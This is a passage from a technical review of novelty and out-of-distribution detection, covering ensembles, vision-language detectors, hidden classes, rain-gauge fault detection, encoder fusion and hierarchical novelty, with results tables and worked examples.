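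The experiment is a narrow test because it treated only the last layer as uncertain. Separate networks can learn different features, agree on all known images and still disagree about an unseen class, such as otters. More data on known classes would not necessarily resolve that disagreement.

Lang and colleagues tested real ensembles of five networks on the closest relatives of known species.

| Method | AUROC, birds | AUROC, insects |
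|---|---|---|
| One network, maximum logit | 0.680 | 0.753 |
| Five networks, maximum of average logits | 0.701 | 0.780 |
| Five networks, disagreement | 0.670 | 0.746 |

Averaging the networks' logits helped a little, but disagreement between the networks did worse than a single network's maximum logit. On the most distant classes, though, disagreement was the best of the scores compared. The networks apparently shared the features that made closely related classes look familiar.

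*Monte Carlo dropout* is a less compute-intensive way to get varied predictions from one network. It repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off each time. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used 50 repetitions and compared the best AUGRC with and without dropout on eight novel data sets for each set of known classes. Dropout improved only one of the eight results when the known classes came from CIFAR-10, but it improved all eight, by 1% to 3%, when they were Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes.

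They attribute this to the number of classes. The amount of data may also matter, since CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and Tiny ImageNet only 500. That would fit Li and colleagues' argument that epistemic uncertainty is less useful when training data are plentiful.

### Combined scores

Distances and logits can fail on different images, so combining them may help. Li and colleagues put Mahalanobis distance and maximum probability on the same scale and added them. On Textures, the sum beat either score alone for some networks. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, it had no clear advantage, and ViM, which also combines features and logits, did not consistently beat the simpler scores either.

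Both parts of such a score come from the same feature vector, so their sum still cannot separate two images with identical features.

### Larger models and their pretraining

Training on more varied data can change the features themselves. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks that covered nine architectures and six kinds of pretraining. Detection based on the maximum class probability generally improved as ImageNet accuracy rose. Above about 75% accuracy, results on ImageNet-OOD varied more, and the pretraining data made more difference.

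The largest improvement came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from the same collection, so these networks had already trained on the supposedly unseen classes. Vaze and colleagues noticed the same problem with a vision transformer that did unusually well on their ImageNet test. Fine-tuning on 1,000 known classes removes the other labels from the output, but the network may keep the features it learned from them.

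Researchers can prevent this overlap by controlling the pretraining. For their bird, car and aircraft tests, Vaze and colleagues started from a network pretrained on unlabelled photographs of places. Lang and colleagues trained from scratch, because pretraining on ImageNet would have meant removing 269 classes of wild animals that might overlap with their own. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier had no such safeguard for the transformer in their comparison, and they acknowledge that they did not fully check it for overlap.

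The largest network that Li and colleagues tested was ViT-G/14, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data. At the 95% threshold, a detector using its maximum logit accepted 45% of ImageNet-OOD images, compared with 85% for a ResNet-18. But the linear oracle still had an error above 0.05 on ViT-G/14's features, and the best ordinary detector did worse than the oracle.

The remaining error is not a fixed limit on what scale can achieve, since the oracle was linear and DINOv2 already has a successor. But the internet-scale training data may well have included many of the test classes, so the error could be higher on classes that are truly new. Li and colleagues found that useful new features appeared only slowly as networks grew.

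### Detectors that compare images with class names

CLIP and similar *vision-language models* put images and text in one feature space. An image network turns a photograph into a vector v(x), and a text network turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector t_c. Training brings matching images and captions together. A user can then define the known classes by listing their names, without any labelled photographs, and score an image by its closest name:

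S(x) = −max over c of cos(v(x), t_c)

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier averaged this similarity over each data set and used the result as one of their four measures of distance from the known classes. A detector can also multiply the similarities by a constant and convert them into probabilities with softmax.

In an invented example, the listed classes are dogs, cats and trucks, and an otter's similarities to them are 0.24, 0.22 and 0.15. If the constant is 100, softmax gives "dog" a probability of 88%. Adding the name "otter", with a similarity of 0.30, lowers the combined probability of the three known classes to 0.3%, which makes the otter easy to reject.

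Names can therefore substitute for the missing examples of unseen classes. A user who cannot guess which new animal will appear can add thousands of other nouns and treat a match with any of them as evidence of novelty. The added nouns help determine which differences in the feature space should count as novelty.

However, the names add no information about the image itself. If images of an otter and a dog produce the same vector, they are equally similar to every phrase, so no list of names can separate them. A language model that receives images only through such a network has the same limit, even if its training text described otters in detail. Training on captions also favors features that people usually mention, which may not include the shape of an insect's wing veins.

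CLIP's broad training did not make ordinary confidence scores reliable. When Li and colleagues used a large CLIP network's maximum logit as the score, 69% of ImageNet-OOD images were accepted as known classes at the 95% threshold. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP followed the usual relationship between accuracy and detection when they trained a new classification layer on its unchanged features, but not when they fine-tuned the whole network or used only class names.

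CLIP may have seen thousands of images of every class used to test a vision-language detector. In that case, a high score shows that the detector can tell listed classes from unlisted ones, but not how it would respond to something missing from both CLIP's training images and captions.

### Where the results and the diagnosis conflict

Li and colleagues call using ordinary classifiers for OOD detection "fundamentally flawed", yet some detectors have an AUROC above 0.98 on standard benchmarks. The choice of test explains much of this conflict. All the results in the table use the maximum logit and ResNets with ordinary training.

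| Known classes | Unseen classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, a collection of scenes | 0.969 |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes | The other four | 0.925 |
| 20 Tiny ImageNet classes | The other 180 | 0.813 |
| ImageNet | Hard classes from its parent collection | 0.751 |
| Bird species | Their closest relatives | 0.680 |

The known classes and networks also differ between rows, so distance is not the only cause of the differences in score. But the highest score comes from a separate data set with its own style, and the lowest comes from a test where the unseen birds look much like known ones and could not have appeared in the pretraining data.

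The pessimistic examples are selective too. A network trained only to distinguish cars from trucks is unlikely to learn much about dogs, but one trained on 1,000 classes must learn many features that may suit new objects. Li and colleagues are right that training on known classes does not guarantee the features a detector needs, but this does not mean the features will usually be missing. In their own results, varied pretraining often supplies them.

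When novelty is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs show unseen classes, and that a detector performs as ViT-G/14 did on ImageNet-OOD. At the 95% threshold, it would flag 55 of the 100 novel photographs and 495 of the 9,900 known ones, so nine out of ten warnings would be false.

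## Studies that add measurements or a second feature space

Better scores and larger networks cannot help when the input lacks the evidence needed to distinguish the classes. In *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020) give the example of community clinics that diagnose patients with a cough and breathlessness. The clinics cannot afford CT scanners, which are crucial for diagnosing lung cancer, so doctors record patients with cancer as having asthma or pneumonia. A classifier trained on these records learns two classes, although the patients have three diseases.

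Lung cancer is a *hidden class* here because the training data include lung cancer patients under other labels. A hidden class is harder to detect than an ordinary unseen class, since the classifier learns to treat these patients as normal cases of asthma or pneumonia. Collecting more records from the same clinics would only add more mislabeled patients.

Low confidence is ambiguous because the classifier may have it for a patient who has cancer, or for one whose asthma the clinic's tests cannot distinguish from pneumonia. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose *exploratory machine learning*, in which people respond to poor performance by looking for new features.

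### Buying a missing measurement

The method has three steps.

1. **Rejection.** Train a classifier that may decline to answer. A wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs θ, which is between 0 and 0.5. If the most likely label has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should reject the input when p is below 1 − θ. If it has to reject too many inputs to be accurate on the rest, the developer suspects a hidden class.
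2. **Buying features.** Choose from K candidate features with a budget of B measurements. Measure the candidates on some of the training examples, retrain the classifier with each one, and keep the candidate that gives the lowest average cost.
3. **Cascade.** Accept the original classifier's confident answers. Take the new measurement for all other inputs and pass them to the retrained classifier. Inputs that it also rejects are treated as the hidden class or go through another round.

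The simplest approach is to divide the measurements equally, so with eight candidates and 240 measurements, each candidate gets 30. *Median elimination* instead uses 80 measurements in each of three rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each round. The eight candidates get 10 measurements each, the remaining four get 20 more each, and the last two get 40 more each. The winner then has 70 measurements for retraining.

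Zhang and colleagues prove that when a budget B is divided equally among K candidate features, the chosen classifier's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by an amount that shrinks in proportion to √(K/B), apart from an error due to the type of classifier. If the developer knew the best feature in advance, the excess would shrink in proportion to 1/√B. Searching among eight candidates therefore takes about eight times the budget for a similar guarantee.

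The guarantee measures loss against the recorded labels, which are wrong for the hidden class. Suppose the clinic's features reveal nothing about three equally common diseases, doctors record cancer as asthma or pneumonia at random, and θ is 0.3. The best classifier rejects every patient, for a loss of 0.3. A blood test that identified cancer perfectly but did not separate asthma from pneumonia would leave the loss at 0.3, because the recorded labels would still be evenly split both among patients with cancer and among those without it. The method would therefore rate this test no higher than a useless one. A scan that separated all three diseases would lower the loss to 0.1, because the classifier would reject only the cancer patients, whose labels would still be unpredictable.

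The method also assumes that confident predictions are correct. If doctors recorded every cancer as pneumonia, the classifier could confidently predict "pneumonia" for patients with cancer, and nobody would order a scan. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhao, Zhang and Zhou, 2021), the later conference version, leaves such confident errors to future work.

The main experiment used 2,000 handwritten digits described by six sets of features. Zhang and colleagues grouped nine of the ten numerals into three classes of three, two known and one hidden. They used each feature set in turn as the original and the other five as candidates. The table gives average accuracy over 50 runs. Each budget is a share of the cost of measuring every candidate on every training example.

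| Original features | Original only | 10% budget, no cascade | 10% budget, cascade | 30% budget, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile correlations | 93.4% | 71.8% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Pixel averages | 92.2% | 70.5% | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| Karhunen–Loève coefficients | 86.9% | 70.3% | 85.9% | 88.2% |
| Zernike moments | 73.8% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 86.3% |
| Fourier coefficients | 68.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 89.4% |
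| Morphological features | 57.5% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 87.0% |

New features helped most when the original ones were poor, raising accuracy by up to 29.5 percentage points. When the original features were good, the search slightly lowered accuracy, and without the cascade, a small budget lowered it by more than 20 points. The method also chose candidates more reliably when there was more room for improvement. It picked one of the two best candidates in 80% to 90% of runs when it started from morphological features, but in 44% to 48% when it started from profile correlations, barely above the 40% expected from a random choice.

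A second experiment used nine motion sensors worn on the body. In the training data, which came from one sensor, jogging was randomly labelled as walking or running. Median elimination chose one of the two most useful additional sensors in eight of the nine cases. In both experiments, some candidate features were informative, whereas a clinic may not know whether any test on its list would reveal the missing disease.

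### What a second space can separate

A new measurement provides a second feature map, phi₂, alongside the original phi₁. A rule that uses both must treat inputs x and x′ the same only if phi₁(x) = phi₁(x′) and phi₂(x) = phi₂(x′). The total variation distance between known and unseen inputs is at least as large for the pair as for either map alone, because a rule given both maps can ignore one.

Two feature maps together can separate known from unseen classes much better than either map alone. Suppose two features each take the values 0 and 1 equally often in both known and unseen inputs, but always match in known inputs and always differ in unseen ones. Either feature alone has an AUROC of 0.5, but together they separate the classes perfectly. A detector must score the two features jointly to achieve this. Adding the scores of two detectors that each use one feature would still give an AUROC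 of 0.5.

The second map must also record information that the first omits. A score computed from phi₁ adds nothing, by the earlier proof about feature overlap. Another network applied to the same photograph may recover details that the first network discarded, but it cannot recover anything the camera did not capture.

### Blocked rain gauges

Weather stations can produce readings that are unusual only in combination. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, studied the Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory (TAHMO), a network of more than 700 stations. A rain gauge blocked by dust or debris reads zero, which is also the most common correct reading, and rain at neighbouring stations is normal too. But a gauge that keeps reading zero while its neighbours record rain is probably blocked. A single day of this is weak evidence of a blockage, because rain can miss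 a station only a few kilometres away.

A blockage is a known type of fault and not a new class, but most of the methods in the thesis work like novelty detectors because they model only how working gauges behave. Tematelewo first compared four:

- The *FZ-filter* takes the median rainfall of neighbouring stations. It counts a day against a gauge that reports zero when the median is above zero.
- *Kernel regression* predicts a gauge's rainfall as an average of the other stations' readings, giving more weight to closer ones.
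- The *joint Gaussian* method fits one multivariate Gaussian to the whole network and predicts each station from the others.
- The *conditional mixture model* uses up to five nearby stations to predict whether it rained and how much. TAHMO has used it since 2019.

Kernel regression gives a station at distance d a weight of exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Suppose ℓ is 60 km, one station 30 km away reports 10 mm of rain, and another 120 km away reports none. Their weights are 0.88 and 0.14. The prediction is therefore 8.7 mm, so a reading of zero counts as evidence of a blockage.

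Tematelewo used clean records from 81 stations in Oklahoma and 23 in Kenya, and simulated blockages by setting some gauges' readings to zero until the end of the year. The table gives each method's shortest average delay in days when it missed at most 5% of blocked gauges and at most 20% of its alarms were false.

| Method | Oklahoma, 5% blocked | Oklahoma, 20% blocked | Kenya, 5% blocked | Kenya, 20% blocked |
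|---|---|---|---|---|
| FZ-filter | 50 | 55 | 130 | None |
| Kernel regression | 16 | 15 | 70 | 60 |
| Joint Gaussian | 16 | 12 | 75 | 62 |
| Conditional mixture | 10 | 12 | 20 | 30 |

"None" means that no setting met both limits. Neighbouring stations can reveal most blockages much sooner than TAHMO's existing manual check against satellite data, which takes about 90 days. Detection was slower in Kenya, where there were fewer stations and rain was less frequent and more local.

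Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms. With 5% of the Kenyan gauges blocked, 78% of kernel regression's alarms were false when the average delay was 15 days, and 15% were false when it was 60 days. Each false alarm may send a technician to a station that is working.

The extra readings also make a detector depend on more equipment. The conditional mixture model cannot check a station on a day when any of its chosen neighbours fails to report. On a typical day, this rules out more than half of TAHMO's station models.

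### When the neighbours fail too

A sandstorm can block a whole group of gauges at once. If more than half of a gauge's neighbours are blocked, their median rainfall is zero, so the FZ-filter treats a rainy day as dry. The other methods also compare each gauge with readings that may be wrong.

How much this matters depends on the size and position of the group. In Oklahoma, the conditional mixture model detected groups of two to five blocked gauges in 37 to 50 days if working stations surrounded them. It had no acceptable setting for groups of six or more, which could include a gauge and all five neighbours chosen for it. In Kenya, none of the four methods could handle three or more blocked gauges at the edge of the network.

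Tematelewo's solution was to diagnose all the stations together:

1. Give every station a trust value of 1.
2. Predict each station's rainfall from the others, giving less weight to stations with lower trust.
3. Lower the trust of stations whose readings differ too much from the predictions, and repeat until the values settle.

The method first reduces its trust in gauges on the edge of a blocked group, because they have working neighbours. It then relies less on them when it checks the gauges further inside. For groups of eight surrounded by working stations in Oklahoma, this reduced the detection delay from 74 to 35 days for kernel regression and from 54 to 42 days for the joint Gaussian method. In Kenya, the joint Gaussian method detected groups of three at the edge in 74 days, but no method worked for groups of four or five.

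Another version looks for the smallest set of faulty gauges that would make all the remaining readings consistent. In the thesis's five-station example, two pairs of gauges explain the readings equally well, and the method needs the rainfall amounts to choose between them. This version failed to meet the limits in almost every test with grouped faults.

A second source of evidence is much less useful if the same event can disable both. A dust storm can disable neighbouring gauges together, but a blocked funnel would not affect satellite data.

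### Several kinds of novelty in camera traps

The thesis also presents Novel-SS, a benchmark of 163,560 images from 225 camera traps in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park. It has ten known species, and images without novelty show just one of them, standing or moving in daylight. The benchmark adds five kinds of novelty: new species, new activities such as eating, new conditions such as night or fog, new combinations of species, and new combinations of activities.

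These changes appear in different features. A system that examines each animal separately can treat a zebra beside a giraffe as normal, since both species are known. It has to consider the whole image to notice that they appear together. Fog, a covariate shift, changes low-level image properties.

Each trial introduces only one kind of novelty, and the system does not know when it starts. The system first processes 500 ordinary images, then 1,500 that may include novel ones, and can request labels for a limited number of those 1,500. A final test uses 1,000 more images. The system must identify the kind of novelty as well as detect it, because learning a new species is a different task from adapting to fog.

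Tematelewo's baseline system did better on many of the five kinds of novelty than a system that ignored it. However, updating the network to learn from new kinds of input, using an established continual-learning method, brought "somewhat disappointing" gains and took far too much computation.

### Content that the features leave unexplained

Another approach is to look for parts of the input that the features fail to represent. In *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) accept Dietterich and Guyer's argument that most detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, and they add a score for new content. Their task is anomaly detection, usually with one normal class.

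They use a *B-cos network*, whose entire computation for a given input reduces to a single set of weights, w(x). Training encourages these weights to line up with the parts of the input that the network responds to. The novelty score is

G(x) = 1 − cos(w(x), x)

If the input is (3, 4) and the weights are (3, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the score is 0.4, because the second value has zero weight. If the weights were also (3, 4), the score would be 0. The full detector adds this score to a familiarity score, the sum of the distances to the two nearest training examples in feature space.

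The proof about feature overlap does not apply to this detector, because the detector compares the network's response with the input itself. In principle, it could react to an otter's webbed feet even if the network had no feature for them. But a good classifier also ignores backgrounds and lighting, so content that the network's response does not account for is not always evidence of a new class.

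Sivaprasad and Fritz tested difficult pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With dogs as the normal class and wolves as the anomaly, adding the new score raised performance from 0.78 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. With trucks and pickup trucks, it stayed at 0.83. The average over ten pairs rose from 0.89 to 0.92.

For these pairs, they compared the weights with the activations of a late layer rather than with the pixels. The score could therefore detect content missing from the final features, but not content that earlier layers had lost. The improvement with wolves is evidence that late layers discard useful information, but it provides little evidence about properties that the network never encoded.

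The overall gain was smaller than the paper states. The paper gives an average AUROC of 0.953 over eight data sets, compared with 0.938 for the best earlier method, but the individual results average 0.946 and 0.939. It also reports about 40% fewer errors on three data sets. Sivaprasad and Fritz counted these errors using the best threshold for each class, which requires labelled anomalies that a real user would not have.

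### Encoders with different training

Feature networks, or *encoders*, that are trained differently can retain different properties of the same photograph. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2 detected novelty better than CLIP when the classes were closely related. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) compared encoders on photographs of industrial products, with one normal example of each product. DINOv2 reached an AUROC of 0.952. CLIP was much worse at locating defects, which the paper attributes to a lack of fine visual detail.

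Layers of a single network can also complement each other. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) selects and combines intermediate layers without further training, and reports consistent improvements in detecting near and far novelties. CLIP's layers provided especially varied evidence.

Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, combined three encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and an ImageNet ResNet-50. The method works as follows:

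1. Fit a density model to each encoder's features for known images.
2. Convert each density into a *p-value*, the share of held-out known images with a density at least as low.
3. Take the smallest p-value across the encoders, and flag the image if it is below a threshold.

If the three p-values are 0.40, 0.03 and 0.60, the combined score is 0.03, so the result depends on the encoder whose features make the image look most unusual. The full method also uses two versions of each encoder's features and corrects for the extra comparison.

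The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the known data. The last column is for CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise and other corruptions. The nearest-neighbour row uses distance instead of a density model.

| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| All three | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.961 |
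| CLIP and DINOv2 | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.834 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |

Each encoder with a density model did badly on at least one test. The combination was never the best, but it avoided the worst failures, which is useful when nobody knows what kind of change to expect.

If the aim is to detect new classes, however, the other two encoders worked better without ResNet-50. Adding it slightly lowered AUROC on both sets of unseen classes and raised AUROC in the last column from 0.834 to 0.961. That column tests covariate shift, so a higher AUROC there means more false alarms on known classes.

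The scoring rule also mattered. Nearest-neighbour distance on DINOv2's features alone beat the three-encoder combination on both sets of unseen classes. It did so again when CIFAR-100 was the known data, with an AUROC of 0.930 against the combination's 0.892 on CIFAR-10 images, and 0.881 against 0.806 on house numbers. An improvement from adding a second encoder therefore does not prove that the first lacked the information needed to detect unseen classes, because the second may be compensating for a scoring rule that uses the first poorly.

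Bhuyan also tried to predict each encoder's strengths from known images alone. One measure, how far an encoder's density scores fall when the images are blurred and noisy, ranked six models (two for each encoder) in the same order as their AUROC on corrupted images. Another, how much the scores vary between known classes, had a correlation of 0.77 with AUROC on CIFAR-100. Six models from three encoders are too few to establish a general rule, but the blur test could help a developer find encoders that are likely to reject known classes in bad conditions.

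Taking the smallest p-value also misses images whose features are unusual only in combination, because it can detect an image only if the features from at least one encoder are unusual on their own. Bhuyan also trained a single density model on all three sets of features, but the model kept each encoder's features in a separate block, so it was poorly suited to finding unusual combinations. The rain-gauge methods find unusual combinations of readings because they predict one reading from the others.

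### The cost in false alarms

Each additional detector can wrongly reject more known inputs. Suppose ten independent detectors each reject 5% of known inputs, and the system rejects an input if any detector does. The chance that a known input passes all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the system rejects about 40% of known inputs.

Real detectors are rarely independent. The total rejection rate would stay at 5% if all ten rejected the same inputs, and would reach 50% if no two rejected the same input. Bhuyan found correlations of 0.17 to 0.39 between different encoders' scores for known images. A developer can account for this dependence by using held-out known inputs to set the threshold on the combined score.

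To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, ten independent detectors can each reject only about 0.5% of known inputs, which makes each one less sensitive. Suppose that scores for known inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and that an unseen class raises the average score of just one detector by 2.5. Used alone at a 5% false-alarm rate, that detector would catch 80% of the unseen class, while any of the other nine would catch only 5%. All ten together would catch 50%.

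Bhuyan proves that, at any fixed threshold, taking the smallest p-value across encoders flags at least as many novel inputs as any single encoder does. But it also flags at least as many known inputs, and the guarantee no longer holds once the developer lowers the threshold to compensate. An extra encoder can therefore reduce AUROC, as ResNet-50 did for unseen classes.

Merging all the features into one distance avoids separate alarms, but irrelevant features can still weaken detection. In the earlier two-coordinate example, adding 1,000 irrelevant coordinates reduced a nearly perfect AUROC to 0.71.

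## What makes an input unintelligible to a system

"Unintelligible" has no settled technical meaning in research on novelty detection. It has to mean more than "new", because a system may be able to describe a kind of input well even if it has never processed that kind. A definition needs to specify what a system can register about the world and how to measure whether what it can't register matters.

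*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) uses three spaces. The world space contains everything relevant to a task. A *perceptual operator*, made up of the sensors and any outside processing of their output, maps each state of the world to a point in the observation space. The system, which the framework calls an agent, maps that observation to a point in the third space, its internal states, and chooses an action. If a detector uses fixed network features, we can treat the feature map as the last step of the perceptual operator.

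Each space has its own kind of novelty:

- *World novelty* is a state of the world that differs from everything in the agent's past experience by more than a threshold. The measure of difference, or *dissimilarity*, depends on the task.
- *Observation novelty* is the same thing after the perceptual operator has done its work.
- *Agent novelty* occurs when the agent cannot map an observation to any of its usual internal states, or maps it to a special state for novel inputs.

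Novelty can occur in the world, in an agent's observations or in its internal state without occurring in all three. A world novelty that causes no observation novelty is *imperceptible*. A transmission fault in a picture of a familiar scene is a *faux* novelty, because only the observation is new. If the agent assigns something new to an ordinary internal state, the novelty is *ignored*. In general, only someone with direct access to the world can test for world novelty, so an agent cannot check for itself whether it is missing something.

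Dissimilarity does not show whether a change is important. For that, Boult and colleagues use *regret*, the extra loss from the agent's action a compared with the best possible action a*:

R(w, a) = loss(w, a) − loss(w, a*)

where w is the state of the world.

### Changing gravity in CartPole

Their main example is CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The agent fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart strays too far from the centre. The state of the world includes gravity, the masses, the length of the pole and the force of each push. The agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

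Detecting a change in gravity takes two successive observations, because the same four numbers can occur under any gravity. If the pole is leaning but not yet moving and nothing pushes the cart, doubling gravity doubles the pole's angular acceleration, so the next observation will differ. Boult and colleagues therefore start two worlds from the same four numbers, apply the same push and compare the observations that follow. By this measure, a change in gravity is an observation novelty, but a detector that scored each observation separately would miss it.

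They then tested agents whose internal simulations still assumed the old world. Each agent predicted the results of pushing the cart left and right, then chose the push that it expected to leave the pole closer to upright. Within broad limits, changes to gravity or the length of the pole made the predictions wrong but did not affect performance. The agent only had to choose a direction, and the better one was probably the same in most cases. A constant horizontal force on the cart did reduce performance, because it changed which way the agent should push. An agent that also had to decide how hard to push might have been less tolerant of a change in gravity.

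### A definition and five cases

These ideas suggest a definition. An input is *unintelligible* to a system, for a given task, if two conditions hold:

1. The input, or the situation behind it, differs from the system's experience in a way that changes the best response.
2. No combination of the system's classes, features and concepts expresses that difference.

The first condition excludes harmless changes, such as the one in gravity, and makes the definition depend on the task. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021) applies the framework to documents and counts new characters, writers and backgrounds as world novelties. A new writer matters to a system that identifies writers, but much less to one that only transcribes legible text. The second condition depends on the system. A setosa flower with the same sepal length as a versicolor flower is unintelligible to a system that measures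 only sepals, but a system that also measures petals can easily tell the two apart.

A high novelty score may come from an input that meets this definition or from one of several others.

| Case | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Known class seen badly | A blurred portrait of a familiar person | Get a better picture |
| Ambiguous input | A face whose expression people label differently | Report both possibilities |
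| Unseen class that the system can characterise | An Angola cat, when the system knows Persian and Siamese cats | Name the broader class |
| Meaningless or corrupted input | Random static from a broken camera | Discard it and check the camera |
| Distinguishing properties not represented | A setosa flower described only by its sepal length | Find a new measurement |

Only the last case meets the definition. The system can't interpret the static either, but neither could a better system, because the static contains nothing to interpret.

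An input can seem meaningless to a system when it is only unintelligible. A well-encrypted message, for example, looks like random noise to a system without the key. Ambiguity also depends on which features the system uses. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example in which two classes overlap when plotted on one feature and separate when a second is added. Patients with lung cancer likewise looked like unclear cases of asthma or pneumonia to clinics without CT scanners. A system that treats every ambiguous input as inherently ambiguous will not look for a measurement that could resolve the ambiguity.

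### Why one score cannot separate them

A single threshold allows only two responses, but the table lists five. More thresholds would help only if the cases always came in the same order. Their order can change because a portrait can be slightly or severely blurred, and an unseen class can be near the known classes or far from them.

*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that a model may give a pixel a 50% chance of being novel either because known and novel pixels overlap there or because it had too little training data to judge. Similarly, the best estimate is a 50% chance of heads both for a coin that has landed heads 49 times in 98 tosses and for one that nobody has tossed, so the estimate alone does not distinguish them. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, there is a 90% chance that the first coin's true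 rate of heads is between about 42% and 58%. For the second coin, the 90% range is 5% to 95%.

Measuring two kinds of uncertainty can help distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) measured aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately for photographs of faces. Faces that people labelled differently tended to have high aleatoric uncertainty, while out-of-distribution inputs had high epistemic uncertainty. A single threshold did not separate the two groups. Using two measures separated them imperfectly. The aleatoric measure identified the faces with most disagreement with an AUROC of 0.897, but the epistemic measure, which should not track disagreement, reached 0.861 on the same task.

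High epistemic uncertainty may also indicate a degraded input from a known class. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that Mahalanobis distance was the best score for detecting out-of-distribution images, but the test images were ImageNet photographs degraded enough to lower classification accuracy by 27%. A detector that does well on this test may be reacting to poor image quality, so the result is weak evidence that it can detect unseen classes.

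Scores computed from the same features cannot reliably identify the fifth case, however many are used, as the earlier proof about feature overlap established. The agent may assign such an input to a known class with full confidence, an error that Boult and colleagues' definition of agent novelty does not count as novelty. Sometimes a lack of familiar features raises the score anyway, as with the otter. The warning would be correct, but the system still could not represent what makes the animal an otter.

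### Naming the closest broader class

A system often has to characterise a novel input before it can respond sensibly. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (Mazumder and Liu, 2022) describes a robot that greets hotel guests. The robot should ask an unfamiliar person with luggage for their name and learn their face, ignore an unfamiliar person without luggage, and call a member of staff if it detects an unfamiliar animal. All three are novel, so a detector that reports only novelty gives the robot no basis for choosing between these responses.

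Hierarchical novelty detection gives a partial answer by placing the input in a tree of categories. In *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) consider a system that knows two breeds of cat and two of dog. It should label an Angola cat "novel cat", a dachshund "novel dog" and a pika, a small relative of the rabbit, "novel animal".

One of their methods works down from the top of the tree. At each category, a classifier chooses among the branches and continues if its probabilities are far enough from equal. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between equal probabilities and the classifier's own:

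D = Σ (1/n) ln((1/n)/p_i)

where n is the number of branches and p_i the probability of branch i. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. At "animal", the classifier gives cats 95% and dogs 5%, so D is 0.83 and the search continues. At "cat", it gives Persian 55% and Siamese 45%, so D is only 0.005. The search stops, and the answer is "novel cat".

A second method adds a "novel" option to every category and chooses among all the options at once. These options have no training images, so the method temporarily removes parts of the category tree and relabels the images that belonged there. If it removes Persian cats, their pictures become examples of "novel cat", and if it removes all cats, the same pictures become examples of "novel animal".

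Combining the two methods worked best. With accuracy on known classes held at 50%, the combined method found the exact closest category for 54% of novel images in a collection of animals, 43% in a collection of birds and 19% on ImageNet, which had about 16,000 novel classes. An inexact answer can still be useful, but this measure counts it as wrong. For example, the combined method answered "cat" for a serval, when the correct category was "wildcat". *ProHOC* (2025) instead counts the steps in the tree between the answer and the correct category, so "cat" would be a much smaller error than "Egyptian cat", an older method's answer.

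The tree alone is not enough, because training must also teach the system when to stop at a broader category. *Arbor* (2026) describes a classifier trained only on specific labels, each of which lowered the logit of the broader category. When tested on held-out classes, it assigned none of the images to the correct broader category and 38% to 74% to a specific known class. Another classifier in the same tests found the correct broader category for 73% of held-out birds. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) notes that many existing methods need a manual setting to balance accuracy on known and novel classes.

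### Recognising a class from its description

A system can sometimes identify an unseen class from a description. In *Learning to Identify Seen, Unseen and Unknown in the Open World*, Parameswaran, Fang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system trained on pictures of motorcycles and told that a bicycle is similar but lighter and has no engine. The system should recognise a bicycle but reject a cat as unknown. They call this task *open-set zero-shot learning*. Some classes have training images, some have only a description, and some have neither.

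The method first compares an image's features with the descriptions of the classes that have training images, and accepts the best match if the similarity is above a threshold. Otherwise, it compares the features with the descriptions of the remaining classes, using a second threshold. Since those classes have no images, the second stage trains on artificial features generated from their descriptions. The method labels an image unknown if it fails both tests.

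The table compares this method with CLIPN, a version of CLIP designed to reject unknown inputs. The first two columns of figures give the share of images assigned to the correct class, and the last gives the share of unknown images rejected.

| Images | Method | With training images | With description only | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Two-stage | 46.1% | 41.9% | 53.8% |
| Birds | CLIPN | 61.7% | 57.7% | 13.7% |
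| Flowers | Two-stage | 80.1% | 51.1% | 61.1% |
| Flowers | CLIPN | 69.2% | 75.1% | 20.6% |
| Scenes | Two-stage | 29.3% | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Scenes | CLIPN | 54.7% | 60.9% | 10.6% |

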